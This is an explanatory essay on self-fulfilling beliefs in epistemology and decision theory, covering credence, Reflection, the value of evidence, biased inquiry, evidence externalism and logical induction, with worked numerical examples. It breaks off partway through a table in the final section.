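# How an agent's actions can make its beliefs true: self-fulfilling expectations in decision theory

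## What does it mean for an agent to make its own belief true?

A self-fulfilling belief is a belief that helps to cause its own truth. A patient who expects an injection to dull her pain may feel less pain for that very reason, and a student who is sure that he will fail an exam may spend his evenings worrying instead of revising, and fail. Two branches of philosophy have an interest in such cases. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, ask what an agent should think in light of its evidence. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, ask what an agent should do in light of what it thinks and wants. (An agent is anything that has beliefs and aims and acts on them.)

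People can usually decide what to believe before deciding what to do. For example, someone can form a belief about the weather, then decide whether to take an umbrella. This order breaks down when the agent can affect what the belief is about. A student who doubts that she will pass an exam can seek reassurance, reconsider, or study, but only studying changes her chances of passing. The order breaks down more thoroughly when the belief itself helps bring about the outcome, because there may then be no settled fact for the belief to match until the agent has formed it.

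### Credence and expected value

Decision theorists measure the strength of a belief with a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. A credence of 1 means certainty that something is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of a person with credence 1 that 1 + 1 = 2 and credence 0.85 that it will rain tomorrow. When exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a rational agent's credences in them add up to 1, so this person's credence that it won't rain tomorrow is 0.15.

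Credences guide choice by way of expected value. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone finds a mushroom and has credence 0.8 that it is a tasty paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap. A good meal is worth +1 to this person, going hungry −1 and dying −100. The expected value of eating the mushroom is the average of the possible results, with each result weighted by the credence that it will come about:

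0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

Leaving the mushroom alone has an expected value of −1, so that is the better choice.

The word "expected" is misleading, because an expected value need not be a possible outcome. The expected value of a die roll is 3.5, which nobody can roll, and nobody who eats the mushroom will get −19.2. A person can also expect, in the everyday sense, a good outcome from an action with a low expected value. The finder is 80 percent sure that the mushroom is a paddy straw and so expects a decent meal, but the expected value of eating it is very low.

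The two ideas are more closely related for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a pass in an exam scores 1 and a fail scores 0. If a student has credence 0.4 in passing, the expected value of her score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which equals her credence. She still expects to fail, rather than to score 0.4.

### The student and her exam

Suppose that this student has credence 0.4 that she will pass if she doesn't study further, and 0.8 that she will pass if she does. She has no plans to study, so her credence in passing is 0.4. She would much prefer it to be 0.8, which we can call her target credence. She can sit a mock exam, rethink what she already knows about her chances, or study.

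Her situation is easy to describe wrongly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an exercise about a student who draws up a table with two rows, "study" and "don't study", and two columns, "will pass" and "won't pass". The columns of such a table must stand for circumstances that the choice cannot affect, but whether the student passes depends on whether she studies. Because of this mistake, the table seems to show that nobody should ever study, since within each column the result is the same and not studying is more fun.

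A sound table sorts the possibilities by how the result depends on studying. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, the student's two credences fix all the numbers:

| | Would pass either way (0.4) | Would pass only with study (0.4) | Would fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | pass | pass | fail |
| Don't study | pass | fail | fail |

Her credences in the columns where she passes add up to 0.8 in the top row and 0.4 in the bottom row, as they should. A mock exam or an hour's hard thought can teach her something about which column she is in, while studying moves her from the bottom row to the top.

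### Direction of fit

Wanting to be at 0.8 gives the student no reason to think that 0.8 is correct. Philosophers usually explain why with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Either list may fail to match the basket, for example by including butter when the basket contains margarine. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises it, the detective corrects the mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper corrects it by altering the contents of the basket.

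This difference is called direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the agent should change the belief, as the detective would correct the list. An agent satisfies a desire or an intention by changing the world, as the shopper does by filling the cart with what is on the list.

The metaphor can be read as a psychological claim that a belief tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and move its owner to act. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, prefer to read it as a pair of standards. An action is good to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy the agent's desires, while a belief is good only to the extent that it is accurate, even when the belief has effects. They imagine that God believes there is now light while everything is still dark, and that this belief causes light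 to appear. Once the light is there, the belief has the merit of any true belief, but no further merit for having produced the light.

That seems right but incomplete, because the tense of the belief matters. "There is now light" was false when God first believed it, but "There will be light" was true all along because God believed it, so it met the standard of accuracy at every moment. The difficulty comes from beliefs about the future, such as the student's belief about her exam.

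A belief about one's own future acts can be false in the same way as a belief about this evening's rain, though some people conclude that such beliefs escape the detective's standard because the believer decides whether they are true. The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* uses the example "I will go to the beach this evening". This belief turns out false if a tsunami closes the beach in the afternoon, if the believer catches a cold, or if the believer doesn't feel like going when evening comes. A person's actions are as much a part of the world as rain is. The argument is convincing for beliefs whose truth depends on what the believer does. In the discussion under the post, its author declines to extend it to the harder case of beliefs whose truth depends on whether the believer holds them.

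### Three routes to a target credence, and a fourth

The student may not be able to simply decide to have credence 0.8. The philosopher William Alston asked his readers to imagine being offered $500,000,000 to believe that the United States is still a British colony. He thought they would be unable to do it, however much they wanted the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary authors agree with him that nobody can adopt a belief just by deciding to, though some dissent about cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. Hardly anyone denies that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. John Locke already allowed that they can direct their attention, gather evidence and choose to reflect.

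The student can take the mock exam to gather evidence. We assume that it only measures what she knows, although a real mock exam also teaches a little and is to that extent a form of study. A good result would raise her credence and a bad one would lower it. She can choose whether to take the exam, but she can't choose the result.

She can also reason better from the evidence she already has. She may have been too pessimistic, perhaps because she overlooked that coursework counts towards the mark or judged herself by one unusually hard paper from last year. She may instead have been too generous to herself. Careful thought corrects either mistake, so it too may leave her at 0.3 as easily as at 0.5.

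Studying is different in kind, as two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* help show. In one, a friend claims that Paul David Hewson is among the most popular singers of all time. You have never heard of him, so you look him up, discover that he is the lead singer of U2, and come to believe your friend. In the other, you walk into a dark room believing that the light is off. You flip the switch, the light comes on, and you now believe that it is on. The encyclopedia reasonably presents both as examples of indirect control over belief. But when you look up Hewson, you choose only which question to investigate, whereas flipping the switch also changes the answer. You can say beforehand what you will come to believe about the light without being biased, since your belief changes only because the light does.

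The student who studies is much like the person at the switch, except that studying takes effort and leaves a 0.2 chance of failure. She can aim for a credence of 0.8 that she will pass, and reach it rationally, by studying. She cannot aim for it by sitting a mock exam, because of Reflection, the rule that present credence equals the expected value of one's later rational credence. Acting has this advantage only for those parts of the world that the agent can change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing Richard Feldman's version of the light-switch case. The student has no control, for example, over who marks the paper.

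She could also reach 0.8 by tampering with her own mind, for example by hiring a hypnotist or planning to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who has broken the law, destroys the records, and plants false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget doing so within months. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults the planted evidence and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She never has to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, because ordinary forgetting has removed the true belief before she forms the false one.

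Both methods can work, but the table shows why they are illegitimate. The hypnotised student has learned nothing about which column she is in, and she has not moved to another row. Her credence has doubled even though her prospects have not changed. Although hiring a hypnotist is an action, it does not affect whether her belief is true. Blaise Pascal likewise advised people who wanted to believe in God to attend mass and take holy water, but attending mass does not bring God into existence the way flipping a switch turns on a light.

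### How a belief can cause its own truth

Tampering with a belief is harder to distinguish from acting to make it true if the belief itself has effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a thought experiment by Jonathan Bennett about the Credamites, imaginary people who can occasionally will themselves to believe something and who then forget having done so. One of them is seriously ill. She thinks recovery is possible but unlikely, and she knows that believing she will recover would improve her chances. So she wills the belief and forgets having done so, and her chances improve. By tampering with her mind, she has also made her new belief more likely to be true.

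A belief can help make itself true in at least three ways. First, it can motivate the believer's own acts. A student who thinks she can pass has a reason to keep revising, and one who thinks the case hopeless has a reason to stop. Second, the belief can affect performance or bodily condition directly, without any further decision by the believer. Placebo pain relief is the best-documented case, and philosophers often cite William James's climber, who is more likely to clear a dangerous leap if he is confident that he can. Third, other people can respond to the belief. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may give her harder material and more encouragement, and the pupil then does well. The same belief can work in several of these ways at once. The student's confidence may keep her revising, calm her during the exam, and persuade a friend to revise with her.

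A belief can match a later fact without having caused it. The teacher may simply have noticed that the pupil was gifted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test: a belief fulfils itself only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. In this example, the test is whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had thought her mediocre.

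Experimenters can sometimes answer such questions by producing the belief themselves. In placebo research, they convince one group of patients that an inert injection is a painkiller and leave another group untreated, so that they can subtract the relief that would have come anyway. One operation for angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, had an impressive record until surgeons tried a sham version and found that the real one had no physical effect. To test the effect of teachers' beliefs, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson (1968) picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the school year. Biggs suspects that teachers in later replications realized they were being deceived. He still regards experiments as the strongest proof that beliefs can fulfil themselves, but he is also convinced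 by a statistical study of Michigan schools that used teachers' expectations to explain pupils' later performance, after allowing for earlier performance and many other possible confounding factors.

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, started from a sentence by W. I. Thomas that he named the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." His first example was a run on a sound bank, but his main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left these workers few ways to find a job other than strikebreaking, and many did break strikes, which the unionists took as proof that they had been right. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking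 had nearly disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. Brandmayr (2022), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, ranks the idea among sociology's most successful theories.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy more narrowly than people use the phrase today. For him, the belief had to be false at first and had to prompt behaviour that then made it true. This definition fits the bank, which was solvent on the morning of the rumour, but it fits other cases badly. Biggs mentions police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable before the attack, but the evening would clearly have gone differently if the police had shown restraint. Biggs therefore requires only that the belief be false or arbitrary, in the sense that another belief would have created another reality.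 He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is going on and think that the belief merely reflected the facts.

That addition is sensible for a sociologist of prejudice, but it would rule out the cases that matter most to an epistemologist, in which the agent knows that her belief will help to make itself true and wonders whether she may therefore adopt it. The broader definition, a belief that helps to cause its own truth, includes those cases. It covers both true and false beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the mechanism.

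Self-defeating and self-confirming beliefs are related to self-fulfilling ones but distinct in definition. A belief is self-defeating if it helps to make itself false, as when a student is so sure of passing that she stops revising and fails. A belief is self-confirming if acting on it never produces evidence against it, whether or not it is true. For example, someone who thinks a certain mushroom is poisonous never eats one and so never finds out.

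## Can an agent look for evidence that will raise its confidence?

The student has a good deal of control over her evidence, since she can choose which tests to sit, whom to ask about her chances, and when to stop asking. But if Reflection holds, and she responds rationally to her evidence and remembers how she got it, she can't count on these choices to raise her credence from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Reflection and its proof

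Bas van Fraassen, who introduced Reflection in 1984, wrote it as a rule about trusting one's later self. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives the formula:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀ is the agent's credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at a later time, and the vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Her credence in rain should be 0.7 on the supposition that it will later be 0.7. If she doesn't know what her later credence will be, her present credence should equal its expected value.

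This averaged form follows from the law of total probability. Let H be the claim that the agent cares about, and suppose she is about to learn whether some other claim E is true. H can be true together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The left-hand side is her present credence in H. If she learns E and nothing else, she should move to P(H | E), her present credence in H supposing E. (Philosophers call this rule conditionalization.) If she learns that E is false, she should move to P(H | not-E). The right-hand side is therefore the expected value of her later credence. The same holds for an experiment with more than two possible results, except that the sum has more terms.

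This result is also called conservation of expected evidence. If learning that E is true would raise her credence in H, learning that E is false must lower it, and the two changes cancel when each is weighted by its probability.

Suppose that the student has probability 0.8 of a good mark in the mock exam if she would pass the real one, and 0.3 if she would fail it. Her credence in passing is 0.4, so:

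- probability of a good mark: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5
- credence in passing after a good mark: 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64
- credence in passing after a bad mark: 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16
- expected value of her later credence: 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.4

A more accurate test would push the two possible credences further apart. A perfect test would raise her credence to 1 with probability 0.4 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.6, which still averages 0.4. Her choice of test affects how far her credence is likely to move, but not the average.

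She can sometimes predict the direction, though. A kind tutor might praise every student who will pass and nine in ten of those who will fail. If the student's credence that she will pass is 0.4, she has a 94 percent chance of hearing praise, so she can be fairly sure that a visit to this tutor will raise her credence. But this praise is weak evidence and raises it only to about 0.43, while the absence of praise lowers it to 0. On average these changes cancel out, so her expected credence is still 0.4.

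Reflection applies only if the agent's future beliefs are rational, as its definition says, and only if she doesn't lose information. Briggs collects counterexamples to the unqualified rule. In one, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she is about to take it shouldn't become 99 percent sure of this now. In another, a diner eating spaghetti expects to forget tonight's meal and to remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. This gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti.

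A subtler case involves a traveller to Shangri-La, whose guides toss a coin to choose between a mountain route and a sea route. If she had gone by sea, they would have replaced her memories with memories of mountains. She goes by the mountains and forgets nothing, but once she arrives she can no longer trust her memories, so her credence that she came by the mountains falls from 1 to 1/2. In all three cases the later credence doesn't come from adding evidence to what the agent knows now, so the proof doesn't apply. Briggs keeps Reflection but adds conditions that exclude such cases, and shows that any agent who meets them will satisfy Reflection just by having coherent probabilities.

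The proof also relies on an assumption that becomes important later, which is that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. This means that they don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The mock exam meets this condition because the student will get either a good mark or a bad one and will know which.

### Why evidence is still worth having

Even if the student can't expect the mock exam to raise her credence, she may still have a reason to take it. The standard reason, which I. J. Good gave in 1967, is that free evidence never lowers the expected value of one's choices and often raises it.

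Suppose she must decide whether to enter for the exam. Entering and passing is worth +1 to her, entering and failing −1, and staying out 0. With credence 0.4, entering has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so she stays out and gets 0. If she sits the mock exam first, a good mark raises her credence to 0.64, and entering then has an expected value of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. After a bad mark she stays out. Sitting the mock and then deciding therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.14, which is better than 0.

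*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the general proof, which has the same structure. An agent who chooses before the experiment must pick one act to cover every possible result, so the most she can expect is the highest average payoff of any single act. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result, and her expected payoff is the average of those best payoffs. This is never less than the most she can expect by choosing now, and the two are equal only if some single act would be best whatever the result.

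Good was replying to A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when one based on less may be perfectly correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar theorem in a note he never published, and L. J. Savage had proved one in 1954. Torsell names another predecessor, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 compared a gambler with more information about a series of bets to one with less.

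Good's theorem has exceptions, because having evidence can be harmful even when collecting it has no downside. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can find out beforehand who the novel's villain is. Learning this would spoil the novel, so she rationally declines.

In another of his examples, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts you would take if you had no evidence about where it was. Someone who has peeked offers you a note naming the right box, and you are 90 percent confident that the note is correct. If you ignore it, you can expect to win the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. This assumes causal decision theory, on which you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best results. The theorem also assumes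 precise credences. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it doesn't hold for agents with imprecise credences, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

None of this gives the student much reason to avoid the mock exam. A more ordinary reason would be that she dreads a bad mark. Good's agent cares only about the results of her choices, but people who look for evidence that will raise their confidence usually care a great deal about what they end up believing.

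### Choosing the sources

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, describes someone who would love to know that his colleagues like him if they do, but would rather go on believing it if they don't. He would therefore welcome an inquiry biased towards finding that he is popular, but Salow argues that no such inquiry is available to him.

The argument depends on Salow's definition of bias. An inquiry is biased towards a claim if, given what the inquirer knows at the start, the expected change in the evidence's support for the claim over the inquiry is positive. The kind tutor is unbiased by this definition, however often she gives praise. Salow measures evidence instead of belief because people can tilt their beliefs by exploiting their own irrationality. For example, printing the case for a claim in a more attractive font than the case against it might well raise your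 confidence without changing your evidence.

Derek Parfit thought that biased inquiry was possible. He suggested that people who are trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists, so that they are less likely to come across reasons against the belief. Salow replies with the example of a jury that has just heard the prosecution. All the facts they have heard point to guilt, but a sensible juror keeps an open mind because she knew beforehand that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts. She should adjust her confidence according to whether the case is stronger or weaker than she would expect from a one-sided advocate.

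A reader who picks up a creationist book to weaken her confidence in evolution is in the same position. She expects the book to contain some facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, and her confidence should already take them into account. If the facts turn out to be less awkward than she expected, the book gives her evidence for evolution.

Asking a friend to collect her mock result and tell her only if it is good doesn't help the student either. If the friend says nothing, she can infer that the mark was bad, and her credence goes to 0.16, just as if she had read the result herself. Salow makes the same point about fishing for compliments. As the fishing becomes more obvious, the compliments mean less and their absence hurts more.

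This reply to Parfit is convincing if the reader takes account of how she chose her books. Many people don't, as Salow acknowledges, and selective reading may be quite an effective way for them to acquire a belief. But it then works because they fail to respond to their total evidence, which makes it more like the hypnotist case than the mock exam case. Salow also leaves out inquiries that rely on forgetting, and inquiries in which the agent's own act is evidence for the claim, as smoking is evidence that one will develop lung cancer.

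### Stopping when ahead

The student might choose when to stop instead of what to read. She could keep sitting mock exams until her credence reaches 0.9 and then stop. Thomas Kelly pointed out that this policy makes sense for someone who only wants to reach a threshold. It improves her chance of reaching 0.9, but only up to a limit.

Suppose she stops testing if her credence reaches 0.9, and otherwise gives up after a hundred tests. By Reflection, her final credence still has an expected value of 0.4. If she reaches 0.9 with probability p, those cases contribute at least 0.9 × p to that average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. So 0.9 × p is at most 0.4, which means p is at most about 0.44. This limit would be the same if she allowed herself a thousand tests or a million.

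This is an instance of a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. In *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) state it for any quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The probability that such a quantity will ever reach a threshold is at most its starting value divided by the threshold. They also observe that the process most likely to reach the threshold makes a single all-or-nothing attempt. For the student, that would be a test that moves her confidence to either exactly 0.9 or 0.

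The gain from stopping is small. If she kept testing until the matter was beyond doubt, her confidence would end up close to 1 with probability 0.4, which is her credence that she would pass. Stopping at 0.9 can raise her chance of finishing at 0.9 or above to at most 0.44. In that best case, the extra 0.04 consists entirely of cases in which she would fail the exam but stopped testing before finding out.

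Salow considers a stopping rule that looks certain to raise your confidence that a coin is biased, but can lower it. You know that the coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you toss it until heads are ahead of tails, which is sure to happen eventually. You then stop with heads one ahead, but that isn't always evidence of bias. Suppose the two hypotheses start at 0.5 each and the biased coin would land heads three times in four. If the first toss is heads, you stop with credence 0.6 in bias. If heads first take the lead on the third toss, you stop at about 0.53. If it takes five tosses, you stop at about 0.46, and any longer run leaves you lower still, because a biased coin would probably have pulled ahead sooner.

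### When agents can't tell what their evidence is

All these schemes fail for an agent who knows exactly what evidence she has received. Some philosophers deny that rational agents always know this. According to evidence externalism, a person's evidence can include facts about the world around her, not only facts about how things seem to her. On this view, when you look at a red wall in ordinary light, your evidence includes the fact that the wall is red. If the wall were white and lit by a red lamp, it would look the same, but your evidence would include only the fact that it looks red, and you couldn't tell that you had less evidence. The view is attractive because it may offer an answer to scepticism, since it implies that a person who sees a wall under good conditions has more evidence than the victim of an illusion.

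Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, shows that externalism together with conditionalization permits inquiries that are guaranteed to raise a credence. Imagine that you are about to look at a wall and smell it. You have credence 0.99 that it is red and made of sandalwood. You give 0.005 to its being white sandalwood under a red light, and 0.005 to its being red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You know that your eyes and nose won't both mislead you. If only truths can be evidence, then on the externalist view the following will happen:

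| The wall is really | Credence beforehand | What your evidence leaves open | New credence in red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sandalwood | 0.99 | red sandalwood only | 1 |
| white sandalwood | 0.005 | red or white sandalwood | about 0.995 |
| red ordinary wood | 0.005 | red sandalwood or red ordinary wood | about 0.995 |

Your credence goes up in every row. The proof of Reflection fails here because the three bodies of evidence don't form a partition. They overlap, since all three are compatible with the wall being red sandalwood.

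Good's theorem also fails. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Your credence that the wall is red sandalwood is 0.99, so you prefer the certain payment. After looking and smelling, you will prefer the bet, whichever row you are in. You can foresee this change, and by your present credences taking the bet would be a mistake, so you should choose before you enter the room. Das concludes that if externalism and conditionalization are both true, gathering free evidence isn't always rational.

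One way to resist this argument is to deny, as Kevin Dorst does, that evidence can overlap in this way. But Das finds it hard to see why a trick of the light should stop you from getting evidence about the wood by smelling it. Another way is to drop externalism and say that evidence consists only of how things seem. Das thinks this leads back to scepticism, because an infant having her first experiences would need a reason, prior to all experience, to discount the possibility of illusion.

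Salow accepts the link between externalism and biased inquiry but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if externalism were true, the man who worries about his colleagues could easily reassure himself. The man asks a friend who knows the truth to show him a red wall and play him a real bird call if he is popular. If he is unpopular, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an illusion, either a white wall under red light or a bird flute. Suppose the man starts with credence 1/2 that he is popular. If he is popular, his evidence rules out both illusions and his credence rises to 1. If he is unpopular, it rules out only the illusion his friend didn't use, and his credence rises to 2/3, so he becomes more confident either way. Salow thinks that obviously nobody could learn anything reassuring this way, so something must be wrong with externalism.

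He replaces it with the access principle: if something is part of your evidence, your evidence entails that it is, and if something isn't, your evidence entails that it isn't. He proves that, under some idealisations, biased inquiry is impossible if this principle holds. For example, he assumes that the agent loses no information and is certain what each piece of evidence supports, so the proof doesn't cover ambiguous evidence. He also shows how to construct a biased inquiry from any failure of the principle.

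Salow admits that accepting the access principle is radical. Brian Weatherson has objected that rational people can be wrong about almost anything, and if only truths are evidence, they can surely mistake a falsehood for part of their evidence. An externalist could also say that the friend's arrangement undermines the evidence, because anyone who has asked for a possible illusion should distrust how the wall looks. Salow replies that one can make the illusion so improbable that looking at the prepared wall is no riskier than looking at any other.

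The dispute is unresolved, but an agent who hopes to raise her confidence has less to gain from it than it seems. Das's bets show that, even if externalism is true, an agent such as the student can be guaranteed a rise in confidence and already regard the resulting credence as too high to base her bets on.

### Evidence that deteriorates

A different threat comes from evidence that gets worse with time. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes a person who finds a lump in her neck that may be an early sign of cancer or a harmless cyst. She has 100 copies of herself made, with the same memories and surroundings, except that every copy's lump is certainly a cyst. Afterwards, nothing in her experience shows whether she is the original or a copy. If she ought to treat all 101 positions as equally likely, and her credence in a cyst was 0.5 to begin with,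 it should now be above 0.99, even though the copies have no bearing on her health.

This result assumes that people should always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence, which Schwarz rejects. He thinks she should go on believing that she is the original, as she did before the copying, and so should keep her confidence about the lump at 0.5. His main principle is that a person shouldn't revise a belief in response to information that she rationally regarded beforehand as irrelevant to it. He adds that someone who became unsure whether she was a copy could predictably lose money. Before the copying, she would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she once went to school, and afterward she would sell it back for 60 cents.

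One could defend the doctrine by saying that the original has better evidence than the copies, because only her memories are genuine. Schwarz gives another case against this reply. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and your credence is 1/3 for each. You look inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure on either day, someone replaces that memory overnight with a false memory of an empty chest.

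Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both of your memories are genuine and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, so your evidence leaves red and blue open and your credence in blue should be 1/2. If it is in the green chest, your credence in blue should likewise be 1/2. Your credence in blue will therefore rise from 1/3 to at least 1/2. By asking for the treasure to go in the blue chest if and only if the lump is a cyst, you could make yourself more confident of good health whatever the truth. Schwarz instead advises staying at 1/3 for each chest, because you know that your final beliefs can't depend on what you saw.

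The chests involve tampering with memory, so a defender of the doctrine may dismiss them as cases of information loss. In Schwarz's last case, nobody forgets anything. You and a man named Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. On heads, you wake in one of 100 identical rooms and 99 copies of Pedro wake in the others. On tails, there is one Pedro and 99 copies of you. You wake and notice that you aren't Pedro. If you treat all the rooms as equally likely places to find yourself, the probability of not being Pedro was 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails. This exactly offsets the coin's bias, so your credence in heads falls from 0.99 to 0.5. You could have predicted the fall before you went to sleep. Schwarz says that you should wake up with credence 0.99.

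Philosophers such as Brian Hedden would object that only a person's present state of mind determines what it is rational for her to believe, so yesterday's credence has no special authority. Schwarz replies that rules such as conditionalization govern how a mind should change over time, and that a mind that could rationally jump from any state to any other would hardly count as an agent. If he is right, the woman with the lump gains nothing by ordering the copies. She would do better to see a doctor, even though she might get bad news.

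## Can better reasoning move a belief in a chosen direction?

The student could leave her evidence as it is and think harder about it. Suppose she works out that her coursework has already earned her half the marks she needs to pass. She already knew her marks and the rules, so she has learned no new fact, but her credence in passing should probably go up. The proof of Reflection is about an agent who learns something new and conditionalizes on it, so it doesn't obviously apply to her.

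### Why a perfect Bayesian can't learn by thinking

Standard probability theory does not allow for learning by reasoning alone. If A implies B, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of B as she is of A. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian, meaning an agent whose credences always obey the laws of probability, must then be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, so she has nothing left to work out.

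Real agents do have things to work out. Suppose someone wonders whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers of this size is prime, so she might start with a credence of 0.11. She then checks whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it. None does, because the number is odd, its digits add up to 14, and it doesn't end in 0 or 5. About 42 percent of the numbers around this size that pass these checks are prime, so her credence rises to 0.42. Finally she notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 97 × 83, and her credence drops to 0. Her credence rose and then fell without any new observation of the world.

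She couldn't have counted on the rise. Only 4 in 15 numbers pass the checks, and the other 11 can't be prime, so before checking, the expected value of her later credence was

4/15 × 0.42 + 11/15 × 0 = 0.11

Reflection holds here because she can treat a calculation like an experiment and knows how often each result comes up. Usually an agent doesn't know these frequencies. The student can't list the arguments she hasn't thought of yet, let alone say how likely she is to think of each one.

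### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues asked what counts as good reasoning for an agent in this position. They describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a slower process produces proofs. They treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Their standard is that no trader with a limited tolerance for risk and an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices. A logical inductor is any reasoner that meets this standard.

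One of the theorems about logical inductors closely resembles Reflection:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

φₙ is the nth statement in a list that a computer can generate efficiently, Pₙ is the reasoner's probability on day n, and Eₙ is the reasoner's expected value on that day. Day m is later than day n. ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the probabilities tended to rise in a way that an efficient strategy could detect, a trader could buy shares early and sell them later at a profit. A logical inductor therefore learns to make foreseeable changes in advance.

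Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs, except when those beliefs are self-defeating. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that "you will assign this claim a probability below 80 percent at ten tomorrow morning". The claim is false if you are very confident of it then, and true if you doubt it. Over a long series of such claims, a logical inductor assigns probabilities that get closer and closer to 80 percent.

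These results concern the long run and set no useful limit on how wrong a logical inductor may be about a particular statement on a particular day. Its creators call the algorithm impractical. It also doesn't choose what to think about, as the student would have to do to steer her reasoning. The theorem is still useful to her as a standard. If she can foresee that an hour's thought would make her more hopeful, she has a reason to be more hopeful before she starts.

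Salow's argument against biased inquiry doesn't settle whether better reasoning can move a belief in a chosen direction, because he defines an inquiry by the evidence it collects, and armchair reasoning arguably collects none. He leaves open whether someone could intentionally bias such reasoning, though he suspects it would be harder than it looks.

### Dorst's word searches

People can often predict where their thinking will take them. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict how each choice would affect his view. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that such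 predictable changes can be rational.

This claim is stronger than saying that rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Standard Bayesian agents can do that too, and *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) studies how. But these agents can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction, because that would violate Reflection.

Dorst's main example is a puzzle in which you decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. The string P?A?ET, for instance, can be completed as "planet". A player, Haley, knows that someone has tossed a fair coin and will show her a completable string if it landed heads and an uncompletable one if it landed tails. She has seven seconds to decide. If she finds a word, she can be certain that the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

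Suppose that Haley finds half of the words that exist and never imagines one that doesn't. A standard Bayesian would say that she learns only whether her search succeeded. If it failed, her credence should fall to 1/3. Dorst thinks that she can also respond to subtle hints that a string is "word-like", even though she can't tell for certain whether she has picked up on any. In his simple model, her credence after a failed search should be 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't:

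| | Probability | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
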